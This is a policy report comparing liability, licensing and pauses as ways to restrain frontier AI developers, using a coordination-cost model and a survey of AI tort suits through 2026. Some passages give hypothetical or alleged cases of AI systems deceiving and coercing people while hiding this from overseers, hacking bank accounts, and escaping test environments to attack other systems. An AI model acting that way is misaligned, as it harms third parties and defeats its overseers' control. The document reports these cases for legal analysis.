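# Liability, regulation and pauses for advanced AI: a comparison of coordination costs

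## Liability, licensing and pauses, and how coordination costs are counted

Liability, licensing and pauses are three ways to restrain the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Licensing bars a company from training or releasing a model until a public authority, or a body it authorises, has approved. A pause, or moratorium, halts some kind of development for a set time or until a condition is met. These companies are mostly frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each instrument works only if separate parties act together, and its coordination cost is the time, effort and concessions this takes.

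### The three instruments

Liability for accidents falls under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever injured them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explained that after a car accident, the claimant normally has to show that the other driver was careless, which lawyers call negligence. Unusually dangerous activities are subject to strict liability, which means that whoever causes the injury owes compensation however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone who blasts dynamite and hits a passer-by with the rubble.

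*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) also gives an AI example. An AI system is assigned to run a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. If a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, sue and win, compensation totals $10 million. The court acts only after people are ill, but the threat of liability is meant to influence the developer earlier. Weil argues that expecting to pay changes what a developer does more than any actual award does.

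Licensing requires approval before an activity begins, from a regulator with the power to refuse. An aircraft, for example, may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed treating frontier models in much the same way. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published its own federal framework eight days earlier. It also included an evaluator, whose testing would be useful, but it isn't licensing because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, the evaluator could not stop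 a deployment.

A pause stops the activity. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the first long stage of building one, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, a halt of at least six weeks by one company. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, launched an open letter calling for a much broader pause. The letter, reprinted in the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

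If a developer planned to start training in November but starts in January, the delay counts here as a small, unilateral pause. The developer has halted something for a set time, and using one term for all such delays is more useful than choosing a flattering one. Amodei would object to the label. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers to talk of pacing.

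A single law can also combine these instruments. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would let regulators block releases, training runs and internal uses. It would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and it would leave companies open to civil lawsuits.

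### Why developers may not restrain themselves

Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and avert an expected $200 million of harm. The benefit to society would be four times the cost. But if only $2 million of that harm would fall on the developer, testing would leave the developer $48 million worse off.

A negative externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Weil regards such harms as the core policy problem of frontier AI. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that developers and their customers collect most of the gains from more capable models, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. His remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause to third parties. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should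 be secondary to administrative regulation. This disagreement over remedies is largely about harms too big for any company to pay for.

Competition adds to the problem. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would gain by cooperating.

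Companies do sometimes hold back. Anthropic's delay is one example, and Amodei says no safety incident forced it. He also describes a "race to the top" in which good safety practices attract recruits, and rivals that lose those recruits start copying the practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

Amodei's November announcement says that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own more capable successors. Amodei recommends requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and one company's policy doesn't prove a theory, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. According to Diario TI, Amodei concludes that self-regulation isn't enough, because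 a single company that failed to comply could put the public in danger.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that if people could reach agreements at no cost, private bargains would remove every externality. Their example, in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, is a factory whose smoke fouls the neighbourhood. If the smoke does more damage to the residents than a filter would cost, they can jointly pay for the filter and still be better off. The obstacle is getting them all to agree on who pays what. Frontier AI affects more or less everybody, and no one can get that many people to agree on such a bargain.

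### Buchanan and Tullock's two curves

*The Calculus of Consent* is mainly about voting rules. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock consider how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can bind all of them. They answer by adding two costs that a single member would expect to bear.

The external cost is the damage a member of a group expects from what other people do. It is very high if any one person can commit the whole group. For example, if every resident could order street repairs at the town's expense, each would order too many, since the others would pay for most of them. The cost falls as N, the number of people who must agree, goes up. It is zero at unanimity, because each member can refuse any decision that would harm them.

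The other is the decision cost, the time and effort needed to reach agreement. It rises with N, slowly at first and then steeply. As long as the group can do without any particular member, the others can pass over someone who demands too much and recruit someone else. When the decision must be unanimous, every member has what Buchanan and Tullock call a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent, and can hold out for the entire gain from the bargain.

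In an invented example with a group of ten, the external cost is 100 − 10N and the decision cost is N², in arbitrary units, so the total cost is 100 − 10N + N².

| N who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decision costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 9 | 79 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 7 | 30 | 49 | 79 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

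The total is lowest where its slope, 2N − 10, equals zero, which gives N = 5 and a total of 75. Requiring all ten to agree would protect every member completely, but the total would be 100, all of it from bargaining. A lower decision cost makes it worthwhile to require more members to agree. If that cost is halved to N²/2, perhaps because the members know each other well, the slope becomes N − 10 and unanimity is best, with a total of 50 at N = 10.

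Buchanan and Tullock also compare these rules with doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing costs each member 80. With the original decision costs, a rule that requires three to seven people to agree is better than doing nothing, and every other rule is worse. So a group that knows it has a real problem may still be right to do nothing if unanimity is the only rule available.

The low point can also fall at either end. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, works through the case where both curves bend the other way. The external cost stays high until nearly everyone has agreed, and each new supporter is easier to win than the last because people follow the crowd. The best rule is then either no collective action or unanimity. The numbers in the table likewise illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for AI.

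This comparison applies the model to AI instruments, whereas Buchanan and Tullock used it to choose among voting rules. They also assumed that people cannot tell whether they will be on the winning or the losing side of later votes, and so have a reason to prefer rules that are fair to everyone. AI companies and governments have a good idea which side they will be on, so bargaining is likely to be harder than the model describes. The rising curve still applies, and it steepens for the same reason, which is that a party nobody can replace can set its own terms.

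### Who must agree, who must act, who can stay outside

Liability, licensing and pauses can each fail because nobody adopts them, nobody enforces them, or they don't apply to the people they need to reach. Each kind of failure has its own coordination cost and a set of parties to count.

Adoption cost is the cost of winning the agreement of everyone whose consent is needed before a rule exists. Veto holders, who can each stop the rule by refusing, matter most in this count, and their number depends heavily on how the rule is made. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock distinguish between changing the share of members who must agree in a group of fixed size and enlarging a group in which everyone must agree. The cost climbs much faster in the second case. They cite towns where a change to a property's zoning goes through unless 20 per cent of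 the nearby owners protest. A stubborn owner has little leverage under that rule, since he can't be sure that enough others will join him.

A legislature resembles the zoning case because a majority can outvote a minority. But a treaty or a pact among companies binds only those who sign it. If a pause would be pointless without five particular companies, each of them can veto it, and a sixth indispensable company would make agreement harder.

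Enforcement cost is what it takes to get people to detect breaches and act on them once a rule exists. Liability requires action from the injured, their lawyers and a court. Licensing requires testers and an agency willing to refuse a license. A pause requires someone who can check that the paused work has stopped, which is why Amodei's September 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with employee-like access inside each company, and he compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

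Non-participation cost is the effectiveness a rule loses when developers or countries outside it carry on as before. Weil favours liability but concedes that strong liability in one country may push AI development into another, and that a court judgment is hard to collect from a foreign developer with few assets where the injury happened. Buchanan and Tullock's rule of thumb is to keep adding outsiders to a group as long as the harm that spills over from them exceeds the extra cost of bargaining with them. For AI, both the harm and the bargaining cost may be enormous.

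Amodei's waiting period shows that covering more developers requires agreement from more parties. Anthropic's own 14-day wait needed only that company's agreement, and Anthropic does most of the enforcing, but every other frontier developer remains free to ignore it. A US statute imposing the longer wait would ordinarily need approval from both houses of Congress and the president, plus an agency to enforce it. It would cover Anthropic's American rivals but not developers abroad. A version that China joined would leave few serious developers outside, but the Chinese and US governments could each veto it. Nobody has drafted such a version, though Amodei's plan does end with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

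Counting parties is a rough way to measure coordination costs, especially when some parties hold a veto. More than 50,000 people had signed the superintelligence letter when the AI Safety Newsletter described it. Their agreement was easy to obtain because they already wanted what the letter asked for, and it did not produce a prohibition. By contrast, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was speaking for a veto holder when he said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as evidence that the administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself.

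Bessent is one official, and the US government could change its position. While it holds that view, though, no pause that depends on its consent can begin, however many companies are willing. One determined veto holder can be harder to win over than a hundred willing participants because, as Buchanan and Tullock argue, bargaining rewards the most stubborn party when a decision needs nearly unanimous consent. They expected bargaining to be even harder between parties who differ sharply and know little of each other's real preferences, which fairly describes the United States and China. An agreement between those two may therefore have much higher coordination costs than one among fifty other parties.

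## How a liability claim works and who must act

An injured person in the United States can sue an AI developer without the consent of Congress, a regulator or any other company. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, tort law puts everyone, including AI developers, under a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property. The adoption cost is therefore close to zero. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, N is one, because a single plaintiff with a lawyer and a court can start a claim. Most of the coordination cost comes later, in enforcing the duty, and much of it falls on the injured person.

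### Negligence, strict liability and products

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury led to losses a court can compensate. Under one well-known test of breach, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss it would cause.

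Suppose a safety test would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, which is an expected loss (P × L) of $5 million. A developer that skipped the test to save $2 million would be negligent. If the test cost $8 million, skipping it would not be negligent, and the victims of an accident would recover nothing, although their losses would be just as large. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay the victims in both cases.

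Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, by considering how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities and usually won't apply this kind of liability to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. A developer that lets anyone download its model would probably raise the second point.

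Product liability covers injuries from defective products, including those with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Lawyers often call it strict, but in practice it combines strict and negligence-like rules in a mix that varies by state. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

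A plaintiff can use these rules only if the court accepts that software is a product. In 2024, courts usually did not, unless the software was part of a physical object. One exception was *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida ruling in which the court treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform for conversations with artificial characters. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a federal court in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025. Under the ruling, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is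 an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app counts as a product when the defect lies in its design, but not when the complaint is about ideas or expressions within it.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces this distinction to litigation over social media addiction, in which plaintiffs challenge a platform's design rather than its content. In one trial of this approach, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. The judge let the verdict stand in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content shown there. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects to win on appeal.

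Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a social network. A social network's engineers build the feed and its users write the posts, but a chatbot also generates the words. Google relies on this difficulty in *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father blames the Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability. Some courts will treat AI software as a product, at least early in a case, but it is too early to call that the rule.

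### Worms, bank accounts and misuse

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three situations in which a developer might plausibly be liable under existing law.

In one example of careless development, researchers testing a model prompt it to create a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. This looks like the easiest claim to win, because the developer ran the test and controlled the containment, and no outsider was to blame.

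Liability is harder to establish when a model misbehaves autonomously. For example, a user might tell a released model to make money, and the model might hack into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Courts usually refuse compensation for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. The developer will say it didn't predict this behaviour, and the victim will answer that it should have. Public warnings about AI agents help the victim's case, and each reported incident makes the developer's claim of surprise less believable.

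In a case of intentional misuse, a criminal might build a destructive worm using a model that a company released without careful evaluation or decent safeguards. Courts may treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause, which frees the developer from liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. Many AI companies would have trouble arguing that it was, since they publicly acknowledge such dangers. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society. States vary in how they treat gun manufacturers' liability, and the same could easily happen with AI.

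### From injury to payment

A liability claim can begin only after someone notices that AI played a part in the harm. If a thief uses a model to steal a woman's bank login, she may never find out that a model was involved, let alone which one. A hacked bank is also unlikely to have evidence as direct as the conversations that often survive after chatbot deaths. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family of Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, police identified his long philosophical conversations with ChatGPT as a contributing factor in his suicide.

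The victim then has to find a lawyer, and the lawyer has to file in time. American injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, so a plaintiff without savings can sue, but only if the likely award is worth the lawyer's effort. In injury cases, as in other civil suits, missing the deadline ends the claim whatever its merits. In May 2026, after a three-week trial over OpenAI's conversion from a charity, a jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had missed a three-year limit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

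Next, a judge decides whether the developer owed the plaintiff a duty. Defendants like to contest this point because winning it avoids a jury trial. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November 2026, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company told a California federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

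If the claim survives, the plaintiff must prove breach, usually to a jury. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so the plaintiff's lawyers must demand documents and question employees. In a memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for several ChatGPT plaintiffs expected to review terabytes of data. They would also need expert witnesses, but many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or have friends who do. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that courts will always judge these questions well.

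Proving causation means showing that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach. In one case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate's lawyers say that neither death would have occurred but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT, which they accuse of feeding his paranoia. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that their complaint also mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol. A defence lawyer will use both to dispute causation. In other cases the model may have passed through several companies, each of which can blame another.

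The loss must also be one that a court can value. Courts routinely value medical bills, lost earnings and damaged machines, and they put a figure on deaths as well. Election interference or a general decline in the reliability of information may do more harm overall yet give no individual much of a claim.

Finally, once the defendant settles or loses in court, the plaintiff has to collect the money, and a company can't pay more than it has. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered bankruptcy in October and began looking for a buyer. Google, a co-defendant with far more money, was also a party to the settlement, but future plaintiffs will not always have such a co-defendant.

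### Why Wentworth would start in court

In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described three possible ways to make AI companies reliably liable. On the judicial path, lawyers win cases that set precedents. On the regulatory path, campaigners persuade agencies to clarify their existing liability rules or write new ones. On the legislative path, Congress or a state legislature passes a law. Wentworth considered ambitious legislation by far the most complex kind of governance project.

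Wentworth would start with test cases. A new rule or statute would achieve little if victims didn't sue, so every path needs an organisation that looks for people with claims and gives them lawyers. The judicial path needs little else, though the organisation must choose its cases and courts with some care. In this report's terms, he noticed that all three paths had much the same enforcement cost and picked the one with the lowest adoption cost.

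He suggested that lawsuits could come from people harmed by hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), celebrities or politicians who appear in deepfakes, and firms whose staff had used models to fake reports. He guessed that the deepfake and fake-report cases would set the stronger precedents. In those cases someone other than the developer has plainly misused the model, so a win would show developers that they can't always avoid liability by blaming the user.

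A commenter on the post thought this was unreasonable and compared it to holding Adobe liable when teenagers use Photoshop to forge driving licences. Wentworth replied that liability is not a ban, because the maker of a product that does more good than harm can pay the damages and still make money.

That reply assumes that the maker captures enough of the benefit to cover the harm. Suppose a model brings its users $10 million of benefit and causes $2 million of harm, but the developer earns only $1 million from it. Full liability would drive the model off the market, although society would be better off with it. One commenter made a similar point about car makers, who capture only part of the value of cars. Wentworth's approach is safer where the harm is large relative to the benefit, and those are presumably the cases he cares about most.

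Something like the organisation Wentworth proposed now exists. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, and the Tech Justice Law Project jointly brought *Garcia* and went on to represent other families against Character.AI and OpenAI. Their main cases concern suicides and delusions, which Wentworth did not list. A lawsuit closer to his first suggestion is also proceeding. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google for defamation over false accusations of sexual assault that he attributes to its Bard chatbot.

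### How voluntary standards gain legal force

Negligence law can also make a voluntary safety standard nearly obligatory, because courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards, customs or best practices as strong evidence of carelessness.

Suppose most frontier developers test new models on networks with no route to the internet. One developer doesn't, and its model escapes and damages a hospital's computers. Even though no statute required an isolated network, the hospital's lawyer can point out that rivals managed to use one and ask the jury why this company did not. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is only one company's policy, so a court would be unlikely to call it an industry custom. If several rivals adopted the same wait, a developer that ignored it would be taking a legal risk, even if no law required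 the wait.

If a defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. Plaintiffs have already made such claims in four of eight early ChatGPT suits described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Obeying the rules helps a defendant but normally doesn't guarantee a win, because a jury may think reasonable care required more.

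Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that, under this arrangement, a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be preparing evidence for a future plaintiff. Some companies may therefore choose not to investigate. A legislature could remove this incentive by requiring the investigation, letting it count in the developer's favour, or applying strict liability to certain risks. However, each remedy requires a statute, so liability would lose some of its advantage of being easy to adopt.

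### The suits up to December 2026

Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. Seven months later, a court allowed her product claim to continue. On 7 January 2026, a little over 14 months after she sued, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* describes a settlement in principle, which still needed a court's approval.

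In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT caused his suicide. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they are suing for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* and 11 other ChatGPT suits proceed together. He also stayed all 12, pausing most steps until a coordinating judge took over.

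Other plaintiffs had asked for this arrangement, and OpenAI supported it. Adam's father and the bank representing Suzanne Adams' estate opposed it. Joint proceedings save money and reduce the risk of contradictory rulings, but a family that could sue without anyone's permission can no longer proceed at its own pace. The group has kept growing, reaching 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

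| Suit | Filed | Alleged harm | Notable step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settlement in principle, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Joint proceedings and a stay, February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | December 2025 | Murder and suicide | Judge refused to dismiss it as a duplicate of the Adams suit, April 2026 |
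| *Gavalas v. Google* | March 2026 | Suicide of a 36-year-old | Google's motion to dismiss, May 2026 |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* | October 2026 | Suicide of a 15-year-old | Filed less than six months after the death |

Plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

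Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, filing separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026 that mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight also raise concerns about "rogue" agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and have committed computer crimes. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

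In November, four nonprofits brought the most direct challenge over the agents, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. It also lists intrusions into an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

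The July escape closely resembles the careless-development example of 2024, with agents in place of the worm. Yet the nonprofits are asking for an injunction, a court order to change the companies' conduct, rather than damages. The state suits likewise rest largely on consumer protection law. Tort law compensates people for harm they have suffered, so a developer pays little for a near miss. A false police report, for example, may waste a few hours of an officer's time, which is hardly worth a damages claim, even if the same failure could have caused much worse harm.

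### Small losses, long delays and private settlements

A large harm can also go uncompensated if each victim loses only a little. Suppose an AI agent takes $40 from each of five million bank accounts. The total is $200 million, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $40, and a lawyer working for a third of the award would earn about $13 per client. A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in their position, can solve this if a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough. The victims still have to discover what happened, and if they live in different states, different rules may apply to them.

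Tort claims can also be slow, taking several years and sometimes decades to go from filing to final judgment. *Garcia* was quick by comparison, and it never reached trial. A developer may release several generations of models while a claim is pending, so the court could be deciding whether the developer took reasonable care with a system that nobody uses any more.

A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before it is resolved. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and before any settlement, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This fits Weil's view that expecting to pay damages matters more than actually paying them. The company was also under heavy public criticism, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

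Most viable tort claims settle, and a settlement gives the next plaintiff no precedent. Garcia had good reasons to settle, as most parents in her position would. But the agreement left only a preliminary ruling by one trial court, which other courts are free to reject, and the parties did not immediately disclose its terms. In October 2026, 17 months after that ruling, OpenAI told a Florida federal court in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

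## Does liability need less agreement than regulation?

The families suing OpenAI did not have to agree with anyone about how dangerous AI is before they went to court. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, builds a general argument on this feature of lawsuits. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree deeply about the risks of AI.
2. Rules made in advance need agreement about those risks.
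3. Liability assigns costs after someone has suffered harm, so it needs no such agreement.

Conclusion: liability suits a divided society better than regulation does.

### How well the premises hold up

Weil describes some researchers who expect an existential threat soon and others who think early regulation would mostly hold back useful inventions. But the level of disagreement depends on the harm. Hardly anyone disputes that identity theft is bad, or that an AI agent could commit it. People disagree most about catastrophes, which are also the harms that lawsuits handle worst, since a company can't pay more than it has.

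The second premise is too strong. Weil writes that passing rules in advance requires social consensus about the risks and what people will pay to reduce them, but a legislature needs only a majority, and its members can want the same rule for different reasons. One may vote for safety testing because she fears engineered viruses, and another because he fears bank fraud. The European Union's AI Act, a broad set of safety duties, came into force in August 2024 while people still disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Weil is more convincing when he says that disagreement tends to produce bad rules, either too lax to help or strict enough to do damage, but such rules can still pass.

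The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Somebody once had to decide that careless people should pay for the injuries they cause, but that happened long before AI, and today's plaintiffs can rely on that rule without seeking new agreement. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* that judges, juries and legal scholars built even America's harsher system of strict product liability largely without legislatures or electorates. They could also reverse course the same way. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose guidance judges often follow, moved claims about defective designs away from strict liability and closer to negligence.

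However, jurors can also disagree about risk. In the earlier example, a developer skips a $2 million test for an accident that would cost $500 million. A juror who puts the chance of the accident at 1 per cent gets an expected loss of $5 million and finds the developer careless, while one who puts it at 0.1 per cent gets only $500,000 and finds that skipping the test was reasonable. Congress faces the same disagreement, but jurors have only one case to decide and an actual accident to examine. Under strict liability, they would not need to make this calculation.

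Before any trial, the developer has to estimate the damage itself when it decides whether to release the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about what economists call a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release are the ones that judge their models safest, rightly or wrongly. Suppose five developers each have a model that would earn them $80 million if released but cause an expected $100 million of damage, all of which they would have to pay for. Their estimates of the damage are $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million. The average estimate is correct, but the two developers with estimates below $80 million release their models.

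Weil accepts that every programme for reducing AI risk rests, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the risk. He would guard against overconfidence by requiring developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to be convinced by their estimates. This is a good solution, but a legislature would have to impose the requirement.

Liability therefore needs less agreement than regulation does. Each developer can act on its own opinion of the risk until somebody gets hurt, which is tolerable when the first injuries are small enough to learn from.

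### Gap-filler or centrepiece

An instrument can be easy to adopt and still do too little. If forced to choose between tort law and administrative regulation, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation. They see tort law as filling the gap until Congress acts, and as a useful supplement afterwards. They note in particular that a court can judge a new technology case by case while a regulator is still updating its rules, and that companies find it harder to lobby many courts across many states than a single agency.

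Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation where liability falls short. He compares AI with climate change, where a tax works well because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly predictable, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse for AI, where it's hard to predict how much risk a training decision adds but often possible to trace an injury to a system afterwards. A regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, so it has less information than a jury will.

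Van der Merwe and colleagues also fear that strict liability could discourage AI that benefits people who never pay for it. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm.

Weil mainly objects that regulation can only require safety practices that somebody has already worked out. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so he wants developers to keep looking for better methods. Negligence law gives them little reason to do so. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI companies and to ask only whether they followed established practices. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm even if it had followed those practices,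 so it would have a reason to adopt any new precaution that prevented enough harm to justify the cost.

The argument from disagreement applies to existing law, but most of what Weil wants is new law. The liability law that plaintiffs can use without anyone's agreement is mostly negligence, which he considers too weak. He thinks courts could extend strict liability to AI without legislation, but that litigation may be too slow for developers to know what to expect. He therefore favours early legislation, and warns readers not to take his case for liability as a case for judge-made law.

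Some harms would fall outside his version too. In one of his examples, Meta releases a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI feels pressure to rush out a system that injures someone. No court would make Meta pay, even though its release contributed to the injury.

### Fifty states and their judges

The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because norms for using AI are still forming and judges without technical expertise could shape its development in ways they don't intend. He also wanted Congress to prevent a patchwork of fifty separate state regimes. When he wrote, more than 1,000 AI-related bills were under consideration across the United States, most of them in the states. Small developers may lack the compliance departments that large ones have to keep track of the resulting rules.

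Weil replies that the government's lack of expertise counts in favour of liability, because the companies, which know most about their models, would choose the precautions. Under strict liability, judges also wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field they don't understand. They would still have to decide what caused the injury, which can be just as technical.

Weil addresses the patchwork of state laws by saying that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability has no compliance rules that could differ between them. Under strict liability, a developer's task in every state is to make the model safe enough that the remaining damages are worth paying.

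He is right about the paperwork. But states can still differ over who pays, who may sue and which defenses are allowed, and Rhode Island alone has produced two quite different answers. A developer has to know the rules on all three to predict its costs.

### Rhode Island's two attempts

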